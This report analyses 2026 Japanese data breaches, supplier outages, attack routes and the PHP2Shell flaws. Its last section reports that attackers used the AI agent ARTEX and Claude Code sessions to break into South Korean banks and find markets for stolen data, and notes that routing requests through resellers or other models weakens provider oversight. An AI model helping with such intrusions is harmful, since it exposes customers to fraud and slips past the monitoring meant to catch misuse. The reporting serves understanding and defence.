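Card numbers are easier to turn into money, but also easier to cancel, as an earlier breach at SOURCENEXT, unconnected with the 2026 attacks, shows. Somebody altered the payment program on the company's website and may have obtained 112,132 customers' card numbers, along with the names, expiry dates and security codes needed to shop online. SOURCENEXT stopped taking card payments the day after card companies warned it of a possible leak. The investigation found that criminals might have used some of the cards, according to the company's February 2023 notice. The card companies monitored the affected cards for suspicious purchases, and customers could replace them free of charge.

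Replacing a driving licence doesn't make a stolen image of it useless, because most of the name, address, birth date and photograph will still be correct years later. The main risk is that someone uses the image to pass an online identity check and open an account or take out a loan in the victim's name. After the Times Car breach, the financial regulator told banks to accept only identity documents with a chip, which suggests that it considered the risk serious.

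Judging by these two breaches, size is a poor guide to danger. The Times Car breach involved 6.6 million accounts, fewer than the 8.72 million records at Big Echo, but customers whose licence images leaked remain at risk even after changing their passwords.

### Fraud and the cost to companies

The theft of reward points at GMO Research & AI is the most clearly documented fraud and one of the smallest. GMO Research & AI is a different business from the GMO trading platform.

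Some of the companies with far larger leaks knew of no misuse. SOURCENEXT, for example, knew of none by 13 November, about a month after its announcement. This is only mildly reassuring, because a criminal may sell or store a list before anyone uses it, and a victim who receives a convincing fake message usually cannot tell which company lost the address. After ten breaches, even a confirmed fraud would be hard to trace to one of them.

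The clearest harm to the companies is interrupted business. Tower Records suspended its online shop while it investigated. Aflac shut down parts of its systems but continued to handle claims through call centres. It also notified the US securities regulator.

The disruption at SOURCENEXT affected its New Year card programs just as customers would be preparing their cards. By late November, the company had suspended online saving and convenience-store printing for several of these programs and had given no date for their return. It permanently closed two other printing and card services. It also had to set up a daily telephone line, email its customers, and look up postal addresses for those the emails did not reach.

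## What stopped working when shared suppliers were hit?

In October 2026, attacks on two shared suppliers, the cloud company IDC Frontier and the messaging company Arcadia, interrupted food shipments, public websites and disaster-alert emails. Breaches at two other suppliers, Scala Communications and KDDI, exposed data about their clients' customers but caused no reported loss of service.

### IDC Frontier

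IDC Frontier rents out virtual servers, which work like separate computers but share the machines in its data centres. At about 3:40 a.m. on 7 October, virtual servers in its first East Japan region stopped and would not restart. Later that day, the company identified the cause as ransomware and said 495 companies and local governments were affected. The next day it traced the damage to four of the region's six zones. *IDCFクラウドのランサム被害、495社のうち194社でバックアップ取り出し可能に 第6報で提供再開* (春夏冬, 2026) follows the incident through the company's first six notices.

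The company disconnected the attacked region from the network to prevent further damage. It also closed the control panel that clients in its undamaged regions used to manage their servers, so those clients had to ask the company's staff to start and stop servers for them.

By that evening, the websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police, the city of Kodaira, the news agency Jiji Press, two football clubs and a zoo had been unreachable since the morning, according to 梅林 (2026), in *IDCFクラウドへの不正アクセス、ランサムウェア攻撃と明らかに 運営会社が回答*. An overseas horse-racing information service had shut down completely. Some of these organisations blamed a cloud or server-management company without saying whether IDC Frontier was involved, so not every outage is confirmed as part of the attack. INTERNET Watch's *「IDCFクラウド」障害の原因はランサムウェア攻撃、ニッスイ、茨城県など495の企業や自治体に影響* (2026) does list Ibaraki among those affected.

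The figure of 495 covers only organisations with an IDC Frontier contract. Six Apart, which makes the website software Movable Type, and Greenwich, which provides services to online shops, both reported faults in their own products, so the outage could also have affected their customers.

The best-documented stoppage was at Nissui, a frozen-food distributor that had to suspend shipments to 1,200 business partners (Sim and Teo). Its subsidiary Nissui Logistics partly resumed work on 9 October. On 20 October Nissui announced that all 17 of the subsidiary's sites were receiving and shipping goods normally (三村, 2026, *ニッスイ子会社・日水物流、全17拠点で通常の入出荷業務を再開*).

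The cloud itself took longer to restore. On 27 October, 20 days after the attack, IDC Frontier still expected to restore service in stages, according to INTERNET Watch's *「IDCFクラウド」が不正アクセスの調査結果公開、データ流出は「ありませんでした」 原因はオープンソースソフトウェアの脆弱性、段階的に提供再開の見通し* (2026).

### Locked data and copied data at IDC Frontier

On 8 October IDC Frontier warned that it probably could not retrieve or restore the data in the four damaged zones. It told clients to rebuild their systems elsewhere from their own backups.

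On 14 October, IDC Frontier found that it could retrieve backups for 194 of the 495 clients (39%). Those 194 had all used its snapshot function, which saves a server's storage as it stood at a particular moment. The company still had to work out with each of them whether the data would be usable. According to 春夏冬, it gave no prospect of recovery for the other 301.

Soliton Systems ran its Soliton SecureDesktop service and the backup server on the same IDC Frontier platform, so the attack made both unusable. The company began rebuilding the service on a different platform (三村, 2026, *Soliton SecureDesktop、IDCFへのランサムウェア攻撃の影響で停止*).

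There is much less evidence that anyone copied the clients' data. Martins wrote on 23 October that the attack had reportedly been linked to data leaks at hundreds of businesses. But on 14 October IDC Frontier announced that it and outside specialists had found no trace of anyone viewing or removing data from the servers in the four zones. It reached the same conclusion in its notice of 27 October. Intruders sometimes delete logs, so the lack of traces does not prove that the data was untouched, but the company's finding is at least based on an examination of the systems.

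The intruders viewed the registration details of 48 clients in the portal that handles accounts and billing. These included company names, login IDs, hashed passwords, contact addresses and monthly charges. IDC Frontier found no sign that they had taken the details.

### Arcadia

Arcadia, a company in Minoh, near Osaka, runs systems that local governments use to send disaster alerts and fire-service messages. A breach at the company affected nearly 800 organisations.

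Arcadia's *不正アクセスの経過と当社の対処について* (2026) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the intrusion. The intruder first connected at 6:26 a.m. on Sunday 11 October and spent the day testing for weaknesses. At 4:39 p.m. the intruder obtained a settings file containing a secret key that Arcadia's services used to log in to one another. With that key, the intruder could try one account ID after another and take data from the accounts that opened. Arcadia noticed at 11:40 p.m., 17 hours after the first connection, when its monitoring showed an unusual load on the database.

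Staff blocked the route at 3 a.m. on 12 October, but the intruder had left a backdoor to get back in. Early on 13 October, the intruder began sending emails through Arcadia's systems, at first about five at a time and eventually 1,000. Arcadia stopped the emails at 7:16 a.m. and later counted 1,423,428 messages, many made to look like balance checks from credit card companies. The city of Saitama learned of a possible leak of up to 34,856 of its records through reports of suspicious emails, according to 三村 (2026), *さいたま市、委託先 アルカディアへの不正アクセスで最大3万4,856件の情報漏えいの可能性*.

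Arcadia shut down two of its systems at 11 a.m. on 13 October. They came back 52 hours later, at 3:10 p.m. on 15 October, and Arcadia then declared all its services restored. The incident had lasted 105 hours from the first connection, according to 岡田 (2026), *「侵入経路塞いだが、バックドアから……」不正アクセス105時間の攻防、分単位で報告 防災メールのアルカディア*.

Many clients decided for themselves what to switch off. In Fukuoka and Saga prefectures alone, at least 43 municipalities had Arcadia contracts, and at least 16 of them had taken steps such as suspending disaster emails or new registrations, according to the broadcaster KBC九州朝日放送's *メールアドレス最大313万件「アルカディア」不正アクセス問題 福岡・佐賀の自治体でも個人情報漏洩の恐れ* (2026). The city of Saga stopped its alert emails, which had 39,657 subscribers, at 5 p.m. on 13 October, according to 三村's *佐賀県 佐賀市「さがんメール」、登録者3万9,657人の個人情報漏えいのおそれ* (2026). Cities that had suspended services themselves did not have to resume them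 when Arcadia recovered, so some clients may not have been back to normal by 15 October.

### Did any disaster alert fail?

Arcadia lists no missed disaster warning, but some messages failed or arrived late, mostly because of its own emergency repairs. At 9:30 a.m. on 12 October, it changed the database password, which cut off programs still using the old one. Automated phone calls failed until 1:58 p.m. One town's fire information stopped reaching outside services, and an automatic reply function stayed down until the evening of 14 October.

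Also on 14 October, a call due from an older fire-service system at 5:12 p.m. went out at 5:35. Arcadia has not disclosed what this call or the failed ones were about. At least one may have been urgent, though no reports of harm have emerged.

In municipalities that had suspended their alert emails, residents could not have received a warning by email. They might have received one another way, but some of the other channels also depend on Arcadia. The company's list of connections to check after the attack includes X, Facebook, the messaging app LINE, Yahoo's disaster app, emergency alerts to mobile phones and municipal loudspeaker networks. A city could therefore have several ways to warn people but rely on one supplier for most of them. The internal affairs minister told local governments to avoid depending on a single provider.

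### What Arcadia's clients may have lost

The same breach may have leaked up to 3.136 million subscriber email addresses and 105,000 phone numbers from the main alert services, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *防災・消防関連サービスへの不正アクセス* (2026), a page on a personal website that collects Arcadia's notices.

Some of the smaller databases were more sensitive. NET119 lets people who have difficulty hearing or speaking contact the emergency services without a voice call. Its records include names, birth dates and home addresses, and being in the database suggests that a person has a disability. Arcadia first estimated that about 13,000 registrations might have leaked, then lowered the figure to 9,020 on 16 October.

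Local government staff were also affected. Kobe suspended a staff system and reported that the names, departments and email addresses of about 13,000 people may have leaked. In Kagawa prefecture, the data at risk included names and staff numbers from the system that calls officials in during an emergency and checks that they are safe (三村, 2026, *香川県、防災情報 メール約2万5,566件の漏えいのおそれ*).

### Scala Communications

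Scala Communications runs i-ask, a system that companies use to handle customer questions. Between the night of 2 October and the following morning, someone logged in to its management site without permission and installed a malicious program (三村, 2026, *スカラコミュニケーションズの「i-ask」に不正アクセス、最大71万3,126件の個人情報漏洩の恐れ*). The program may have collected data belonging to several client companies on the same server. Scala said 713,126 records from up to five clients may have leaked, and it was still working out how many people those records covered (テレ朝NEWS, 2026, *企業向け問い合わせ受付システムに不正アクセス 最大5社から71万件余の情報漏洩か*).

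The brokerage Daiwa Securities announced on 5 October that about 220,000 records might have leaked. According to *大和証券、22万件情報漏えいか 顧客約11万人の口座番号も* (梅林, 2026), they included the names, email addresses and account numbers of about 110,000 customers. The rest included questions that did not identify anyone.

Citizen Watch's possible leak covered data on about 100,000 people, including home addresses and phone numbers (三村, 2026, *シチズン時計、委託先 スカラコミュニケーションズへの不正アクセスで約10万人の個人情報漏洩の可能性*). The insurer Sompo Japan followed with a possible leak of about 60,000 records from enquiries about its Smiling Road service (三村, 2026, *損保ジャパン、約6万件の顧客情報漏えいの可能性 大和証券・シチズン時計と同じ委託先に不正アクセス*).

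These three clients account for roughly 380,000 of the 713,126 records. If all the records were counted the same way, about 330,000 came from the remaining one or two companies.

On 23 October, Nomura Securities disclosed that client email addresses may have leaked from i-Port, its service for financial institutions. Attackers had broken into Yumirlink, the contractor that sends i-Port's emails, according to *野村證券「i-Port」で顧客メールアドレスなど漏えいの可能性、委託先 ユミルリンクへの不正アクセスが波及* (三村, 2026).

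### KDDI and its revised figures

KDDI detected intruders in its email platform on 17 June and blocked them. In late June, it first estimated that the breach might affect up to 14.2 million accounts at six internet providers (ThaiCERT, *KDDI Discloses Data Breach Potentially Affecting Up to 14.2 Million Email Accounts*, 2026). On 6 July, it revised the estimate to 12.2 million email addresses and 7.6 million passwords (ThaiCERT, *KDDI Discloses Data Breach Affecting More Than 12 Million People*, 2026).

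The first estimate was an upper limit that counted every account whose data the intruders might have reached, including unused accounts and those of former customers. By July, KDDI had investigated further and could report what the intruders had accessed. The new figure was about 2 million (14%) lower.

KDDI Web Communications was also missing from the later list of affected providers, though it had been on the June list. The later list contained only STNet, JCOM, Chubu Telecommunications, Nifty and BIGLOBE. Removing one provider may explain part of the fall, but KDDI's published totals do not show how much.

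The July update was worse news in other respects. KDDI now dated the start of the intrusion to 16 May, about a month before it noticed. In its June report, KDDI had described the passwords as hashed or encrypted, but in July it said this was true of only some of them. It had not specified how many might have been stored in readable form.

KDDI began changing the passwords on affected accounts and arranged for the providers to force resets for people who rarely used their email. A review on 23 June, six days after detection, confirmed that the software flaw had been fixed. New passwords can keep an intruder out of the mailboxes, but the addresses and any messages already read remain exposed.

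### The four breaches compared

| Supplier | Clients affected | Loss of service | Exposure of data | Timing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC Frontier | 495 | Virtual servers in four zones stopped | Registration details of 48 clients viewed; no trace of theft from the servers | Outage from 7 October; staged return still to come on 27 October |
| Arcadia | Nearly 800 | Two systems shut down; some calls failed or came late | Up to 3.136 million email addresses from the main alert services | Intrusion on 11 October; all services back on 15 October |
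| Scala Communications | Up to 5 | None reported | Up to 713,126 records | Intrusion overnight on 2–3 October |
| KDDI | 5 providers (6 in the first estimate) | None reported | 12.2 million email addresses and 7.6 million passwords | Intrusion from 16 May; detected on 17 June |

The number of clients is a poor guide to how many people a breach affects. The KDDI breach affected only five providers but exposed nearly four times as many email addresses as the maximum for Arcadia's main alert services, which had hundreds of clients. An internet provider may bring millions of customers to a shared system, while a small town may bring a few thousand subscribers.

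Arcadia's shutdown lasted two days, while the IDC Frontier outage lasted at least 20. The difference was probably due mostly to what the attackers had done to the systems. Arcadia's database and programs still existed, so staff could correct the altered entries by hand, check the source code for tampering and restart. IDC Frontier's clients had servers that would not start and, in many cases, data that the company could not promise to recover.

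The breaches at KDDI and Scala caused no outage, but that is a poor measure of how serious they were. KDDI's intruders could read account data for a month while the email service kept working.

### Why the clients' own defences did not help

A company's firewalls and login checks protect its own network. Daiwa's customer data was on Scala's server, and the intruder entered through Scala's management site, so the attack did not pass through Daiwa's defences. The internet providers that used KDDI's platform did not run the software with the flaw, so they could not have fixed it themselves.

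Suppliers normally separate their clients' data so that an official in one city cannot open another city's records. ぱふぅ家のホームページ explains why an intruder may still reach other cities' data. If all the cities use one application that selects records by city, a fault in its permission checks can expose every city at once. Giving each city its own database doesn't solve the problem if a single maintenance account can open them all.

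The page is a general explanation written before Arcadia published the details of its breach, but Arcadia's later account fits it well. The stolen key belonged to the shared system, not to any one municipality, so having a strong password probably didn't make a city any safer.

Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute, told Sim and Teo that companies must look for single points of failure in the services they outsource. A single point of failure is a component with no substitute, so everything that depends on it stops when it does. IDC Frontier's cloud was a single point of failure for Nissui's warehouses. Soliton had a backup, but it depended on the same platform as the service it was meant to protect.

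Such dependencies can be hard to find because a company's contract may mention only its direct supplier. For example, a company may buy a website from one firm, which rents servers from a second, which uses a third firm's cloud.

Kiuchi also called for continuity plans with strict access controls for outside partners. IDC Frontier's clients could have shortened the interruption with a continuity plan, for example by keeping a recent backup with another provider and rehearsing how to use it. Such a plan would not have helped the Daiwa customers whose account numbers may have leaked, because a backup does not prevent leaks.

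Access controls limit what a supplier can reach inside a client's network, but in these four cases the reported damage was on the suppliers' own systems. To reduce that kind of loss, a client has to give the supplier less data and have it delete what is no longer needed. KDDI's platform still held details of former customers and unused accounts, which could have been removed before the breach.

The supplier also largely decides when a shutdown happens. In November the web company Infonet found unauthorised access to shared servers running infoCMS, its system for managing clients' websites. It took the sites on those servers offline from about 8 p.m. on the 21st, and four days later it was still investigating whether any data had leaked, according to 日本時事新聞's *サイト制作の「infoCMS」に不正アクセス、顧客のWebサイトを停止 データ流出の有無は調査中* (2026).

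## How did the attackers get in, and why was Japan exposed?

Most victims have not explained how the intruders got in. 瀬治山 sorted the 81 web breaches that became public from July to 6 October 2026 by the cause each company gave.

| Cause given by the company | Breaches |
|---|---|
| Flaw in a product, such as site-building software, a plug-in or an analytics tool | 9 |
| Misused login details or attacks on passwords | 4 |
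| Faulty settings or access controls on the site | 3 |
| Not enough explanation to tell | 65 |

Sixteen explained cases are too few to show which route was most common. The companies that gave explanations may also be atypical, since it is probably easier for a company to name a flaw in someone else's product than to admit its own mistake. Some companies described what the intruders did without saying how they got in. Intruders installed or ran malicious programs in 11 breaches, took data through a database or an interface in nine, and created accounts or access keys in six. Some breaches are counted more than once.

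瀬治山 also had information from log analysis and work with victims, which points to a different mix. These attackers seem to have searched each site for any mistakes, trying one approach after another until they reached some data.

### Mistakes in a company's own website or app

A website that holds customer data has to check that each request comes from someone allowed to make it. 瀬治山 describes sites where this check was missing or too weak. Some let anonymous visitors use functions meant for members, and others returned more data than the page needed. The attackers looked for these mistakes by using the sites much as a customer would. They may also have found functions that let administrators download data in bulk, which would help explain how they took so much.

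Attackers used to exploit mistakes in companies' own systems less often because each site takes separate work. A flaw in a popular product may let attackers into thousands of sites, while a mistake in one company's booking system lets them into only that one. No software update can fix these mistakes everywhere, so each owner has to find its own. Security tests can miss them because companies often leave out the administrators' pages that the public cannot see.

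Phone apps have the same weakness, but it is less visible. An app gets most of its data from the company's server through an interface (API), and some apps contain a key that identifies where a request came from. The company cannot keep this key secret because every customer has a copy of the app. 瀬治山 found cases in which attackers had extracted the key and used it to send requests that looked legitimate. A server is safer if it checks each user's rights, rather than the key, when deciding what data to release. According to *PHPの脆弱性「php2shell」、総理の呼びかけから50時間* (bizfix, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous technology blogger, JPCERT/CC has also pointed to the misuse of app interfaces.

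In the clearest published example of a breach through an interface, intruders at the software seller SOURCENEXT sent automated requests to an API that returned customers' passwords already decrypted. Yakiniku King's data leaked from the system behind its phone app, which is consistent with the same kind of breach but does not show what weakness the intruders used.

### Exposed keys and misused logins

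Programs also need passwords and keys to log in to one another, and developers often store these in a settings file. At the messaging company Arcadia, the intruder got one of these files and used the key in it to reach clients' accounts.

A scan of 126 smaller Japanese companies found exposed keys for Amazon's cloud at five of them and for Google's services at three, according to *ASM 診断および事例集作成業務 実施報告書* (2026), a report from the government-backed Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). Seven companies had left a page online that displays a server's PHP settings. The companies had volunteered for the scan and nearly all had 300 employees or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the large companies that were attacked.

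Intruders can also simply log in, as someone did at Scala Communications' management site. 瀬治山 also saw attacks on weak administrator passwords. A second login step, such as a code from an authentication app, would stop many of these attacks.

### Old software and flaws in other companies' products

The attackers who breached KDDI exploited a flaw in another company's software that had no fix yet. INTERNET Watch reported in October that IDC Frontier had traced the ransomware attack against it to a flaw in open-source software.

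Such unknown flaws do not seem to have driven the rise in web breaches. As of 7 October, 瀬治山 knew of no confirmed case in the series where attackers had used AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software. Attackers did use known flaws, which usually have a fix, so a break-in through one often means that nobody had installed the update.

Many companies in Japan are slow to install even urgent fixes on internet-facing systems, according to KPMG Japan's *Cyber Security Survey 2026* (2026), a survey of 424 listed companies conducted in October and November 2025. IPA's scan of 126 companies found a serious flaw published in 2024 at seven of them. Another company was running a Microsoft web server that Microsoft no longer supported.

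Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), which examines three sets of servers used to attack Japanese organisations, reports that attackers still get in through faulty settings and outdated systems exposed to the internet. Few companies have published a cause, so it is harder to link outdated software to a named victim. SOURCENEXT said its system was old, which explains why the passwords were readable but not how the intruders reached them.

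Ransomware attackers have favoured somewhat different routes. 春夏冬's article on the police figures for the first half of 2026 names contractors and VPNs, the systems that let staff connect to a company network from outside. IPA's scan found at least seven companies whose VPN equipment was visible from the internet. This shows an attacker which product to study, though it is not a flaw in itself.

### PHP2Shell

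On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. The fear was that an attacker could use them to take control of a server. An estimated 70% of the world's web systems use PHP, according to News On Japan's *PHP Security Flaw Forces Shutdowns Across Japan, Including Takaichi's Website*. That evening Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi publicly urged organisations to install the fixes.

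Many organisations took services offline while they did so. Mizuho Bank and Daiwa Securities carried out emergency maintenance, and MUFG Bank suspended services including online applications for investment trust accounts, according to Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported in Japan* (2026). The railway company JR West said its group had suspended about 60 websites. The restaurant company Zensho turned off app services for its Sukiya and Hama-sushi chains, and the finance and health ministries suspended parts of their sites. SoftBank also took services offline, according to Stan's *Japan to set up AI hacker team as PHP flaws knock services offline* (2026).

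The shutdowns were precautions, and on 22 October the government's chief spokesman had no reports of damage from the flaws. The harm bizfix had documented by the following night came from the shutdowns. Two online games closed for good because their operators found the flaws too difficult to deal with, and the operator of a third expected it to be offline for more than a week.

The PHP flaws became public too late to explain the wave. 瀬治山 had counted 25 leaks in October by the 9th, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*, and reports to the privacy regulator had jumped by the 16th. Amazon's cloud business first saw an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, bizfix reports. By then, intruders had already broken into IDC Frontier, Arcadia and SOURCENEXT. Attackers may have exploited the flaws earlier without being noticed,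 but that is a guess.

According to bizfix, the Japanese company Valtec, which supplies software for shop tills and staff timekeeping, mistakenly blamed the PHP flaws for a break-in that had exploited a flaw in its own service. Valtec announced on 22 October that an attack on the PHP flaws had probably exposed customer information. It withdrew that explanation the next day, having confused its work on the PHP fixes with the break-in. By late on 23 October, bizfix had found no officially confirmed break-in through the PHP flaws anywhere.

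Attackers soon afterwards exploited the flaws on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). None of these reports traces a Japanese breach to the flaws. Mass break-ins may have been absent partly because the circulating attack code failed on standard PHP installations, and an attacker needed detailed knowledge of the particular server.

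### Ageing systems

The usual explanations for Japan's exposure describe conditions that existed long before July 2026. They may help explain why so many attacks succeeded, but none alone can explain why breaches jumped that summer.

Old systems are common. *デジタル・サイバーセキュリティWG 第１回 事務局参考資料* (2026), a paper from Japan's Digital Agency and economy ministry (METI), cites a government survey in which 61% of companies had systems that were costly and difficult to maintain or improve. The share was higher among large companies than among small ones. The survey measured the burden on the business rather than security, and an old system that nobody can reach from the internet is fairly safe. But a company that struggles to change its software will also struggle to update it quickly, and the PHP episode showed that the remaining choice is then to switch the software off.

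Old software is also a problem outside Japan. According to bizfix, the security firm Qualys estimated that 71% of PHP installations worldwide, about 110 million, were running versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. A survey of Japan alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the country is unusually far behind.

The mistakes that 瀬治山 describes do not depend on age either. A company can launch a new phone app with a badly designed interface.

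### Dependence on outside suppliers

The evidence for this explanation is stronger, at least as a description of how damage reaches Japanese companies. In KPMG Japan's survey, 27.2% of companies had been attacked through a domestic contractor or business partner in the previous year. These attacks had disrupted or damaged the business at 10.8% of companies, a higher share than for any other route in the survey. Another 28.0% did not know whether they had been attacked this way.

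Only 13.9% of companies regularly audited their contractors' security, and only about a third had security guidelines for contractors. Two thirds of financial companies had such guidelines, compared with one tenth of those in travel, leisure and restaurants. That last group included only about ten companies, so its figure is imprecise, but restaurant chains were among the companies that lost the most customer data in 2026.

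IPA's *情報セキュリティ10大脅威 2026 [組織編]* (2026), a list of threats to organisations chosen by a panel of specialists, ranked attacks through suppliers and contractors second. Such attacks had made the list for eight years running.

Outsourcing can also mean that one weakness leads to many announcements. News On Japan reported that Yamaha Motor had to announce a possible leak affecting about 1,600 members after intruders breached a company that ran its online user community. Outsourcing therefore helps explain why so many organisations were affected, but not why 瀬治山's count rose so steeply, since that count includes each supplier breach only once.

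### Shortage of security staff

In KPMG Japan's survey, 89.1% of companies were short of security staff, up from 75.5% a year earlier, and 39.4% had no dedicated security unit. Only about one in ten of the companies surveyed responded, and they may have been more worried about security or better organised than the rest.

A shortage of staff plausibly leads to breaches, because people have to install updates, read access logs and question contractors. More staff might have helped SOURCENEXT catch its intruders before they finished, though nothing published about the case shows that staffing delayed the discovery.

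KPMG Japan found that companies with worse staff shortages tended to have larger losses, though the link is weak. About 76% of adequately staffed companies reported no financial loss, compared with about 64% of understaffed ones. Only 41 companies were adequately staffed, so the difference could be due to chance. Larger companies also tended to lose more, whatever their staffing.

KPMG Japan describes the shortage of security specialists as global. The shortage could explain why attackers did better in Japan only if it were worse there than elsewhere, which the survey did not test.

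### Large stores of customer data

Japan is a rich target. Anderson and colleagues cite its industrial groups, which are important to the world's technology supply chain, and its pool of savings, the second largest in the world. Japanese companies also hold very large customer lists. The number of leaks involving at least a million records rose sharply in 2026, according to a National Cybersecurity Office paper reported by ScanNetSecurity.

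Some of these lists were larger than necessary because companies such as KDDI had kept former customers' details. This helps explain the size of the losses, but not why the attackers chose these companies.

The attackers seem to have attacked public systems indiscriminately, and 瀬治山 thinks that once a method worked, they looked for other sites built similarly. If so, they found the big customer lists partly by trying many sites.

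### The language barrier

Many foreign criminals used to avoid Japan because they could not write convincing Japanese or negotiate in it. AI can now do both. In KPMG Japan's report, a senior executive at the online retailer Rakuten says attackers' use of AI has brought down the language barrier.

The argument is strongest for email fraud. In KPMG Japan's survey, 52.8% of companies had been targets of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), compared with about 48% a year earlier. The earlier figure comes from only 112 companies, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The share targeted by other attacks that manipulate employees rose more clearly, from about 7% to 17%. KPMG Japan connects the increase with more natural Japanese from AI, but its survey did not establish who or what wrote the messages.

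Ransomware attackers also need language skills to convince a victim that they hold its data and then agree on a price. A senior researcher at a British defence and security institute, whom News On Japan does not name, argued that AI has made such talks with Japanese victims almost instant. Yet the police count of ransomware cases rose only slightly in the first half of 2026, though S2W's figures suggest a much larger increase.

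Language matters much less for the web breaches themselves. The interface behind a Japanese shopping app works in much the same way as one behind a French app, and attackers can copy a database without communicating with its owner. If better Japanese in phishing messages had let the attackers in, stolen logins should appear often among the causes. Companies blamed misused logins or attacks on passwords in only four of the 81 cases, and some of those may not have involved phishing. The 65 unexplained cases could include more such attacks.

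The timing does not fit well either. AI systems improved gradually at Japanese and could write it well long before July 2026, but the weekly number of web breaches roughly quadrupled in one summer. The loss of the language barrier probably made Japan more attractive to extortionists and fraudsters, and it may have made stolen customer data easier to use, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden rise in thefts from websites.

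### Was Japan hit harder than other countries?

Tom Kellermann of TrendAI, a unit of Trend Micro, told Anderson and colleagues that Japan was experiencing an unusually dramatic rise in cybercrime. The ransomware group Qilin, which attacked the brewer Asahi in 2025, has called Japan's computer security among the weakest in the world. Neither gave figures to support the comparison. Kellermann's company sells protection against such attacks, and Qilin makes money by extortion, so it benefits when victims feel defenceless.

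National breach counts are hard to compare because reporting rules differ. Japan's rules cover even the smallest leaks caused by unauthorised access, while European Union law exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk. Japan could therefore record more breaches than an EU country that suffered the same attacks. Adjusting for population would not remove this difference.

Security spending is one of the few areas in which KPMG Japan compares Japanese companies with foreign ones. The most common answer in its survey was that security took between 1% and 5% of the IT budget, while an overseas survey put the figure at about 9%. KPMG Japan suggests that foreign companies may be spending nearly twice as much. But almost a quarter of the Japanese companies did not know their own figure, and the two surveys may not have covered similar businesses. About 40% of the Japanese companies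 spent at least 5%, up from 24% a year earlier. Lower spending is a reason to expect more successful attacks, but spending figures do not measure how many occurred.

Other countries faced similar problems in 2026. According to Hong (2026), the technology site TechCrunch had by June described leaks of personal data, attacks through suppliers and attacks on critical infrastructure as rising together, with examples from the United States and Europe. Attackers also used the AI agent ARTEX against banks in South Korea. Like Japan, the Netherlands and Finland shut down services because of the PHP vulnerability. The Netherlands took its government portal and its DigiD login system offline, and Finland suspended all its public-facing government services, according to 林 (2026), in *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響*.

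It is therefore still unclear whether Japan had more breaches than comparable countries. Counts of altered websites would be better evidence because they depend less on victims' reports, but they would miss intruders who only copied data, such as a customer list.

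## What evidence shows that AI was used?

Investigators have found AI hacking tools on servers that attackers used to target Japanese companies, and eight of the targeted companies announced leaks in September or October 2026. This is good evidence that attackers used AI in some of the breaches. Nobody has published comparable evidence for most of the others, including those in July and August, when the surge began.

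The best evidence comes from attack servers, the computers from which attackers scan targets, run tools and store results. These servers may still hold the AI tool, its instructions and its notes on earlier work. Investigators have also studied the logs of attacked websites, which list the requests each site received. Analysts can see from these logs what an attacker tried, but they have to infer whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent chose each step.

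### The South Korean banks

The first server evidence came from South Korea, where a series of bank breaches became public on 30 September. By 6 October, the breaches had reportedly exposed data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of them. Its exposed data included customers' names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89.

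Officials already believed that the attackers had used ARTEX, the Chinese-developed AI agent. The American security company CrowdStrike made evidence for this public on 7 October in its report *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's researchers traced the attacks to one IP address, a number that identifies a device on the internet. The server at that address was running ARTEX and had an open directory, a folder that anyone could browse from the web. The folder contained a document with instructions in Chinese for Claude Code to carry out a penetration test. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets a language model write software and run commands on a computer.

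The same document included another IP address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main base. Open directories at that address contained ARTEX's settings, histories of Claude Code sessions and the notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions. The researchers could therefore read some of the attacker's requests instead of inferring them from the banks' logs.

The targets in these records overlapped with those in earlier press reports about the breaches, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site BleepingComputer. This overlap is much stronger evidence linking the AI tools to actual attacks than a copy of ARTEX on a server would be.

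Coker reported that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. The intruder reportedly got into a system that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications at one bank and a system that supports employees' mobile work at another. The attacker also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that sell stolen Korean data. In another session, the user asked for a CV and supplied personal details, which CrowdStrike used to describe a possible suspect.

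CrowdStrike's evidence does not show how large the campaign was. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reported that the full extent of the breaches and the amount of stolen data remained unconfirmed. Smalley reported that South Korean authorities had also found 33 IP addresses linked to at least 12 countries. The attacker may have sent requests through many other computers to hide their origin, or someone else may have carried out some of the attacks.

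CrowdStrike could read so much only because the attacker had left folders open. A more careful attacker could use the same tools and leave nothing to find, so discoveries like this one cannot show how common AI is among attackers.

### Claude Code and the models behind it

Traces of Claude Code do not prove that the bank attacker used one of Anthropic's models, though news reports often said the attacker used Claude. Claude Code is a program, and its user can connect it to another company's model. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, for additional Claude Code sessions. Bot Mutiny points out that it is unclear which model ran the attacker's other sessions. Another company's model may have answered when the attacker asked "Claude" where to sell stolen data.

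ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably accessed the model through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account, which would have made the attacker harder to notice or block.

Anthropic can monitor requests to its own models and close accounts that misuse them, but it is probably much less able to see what someone types into Claude Code when the requests go to another company's model.

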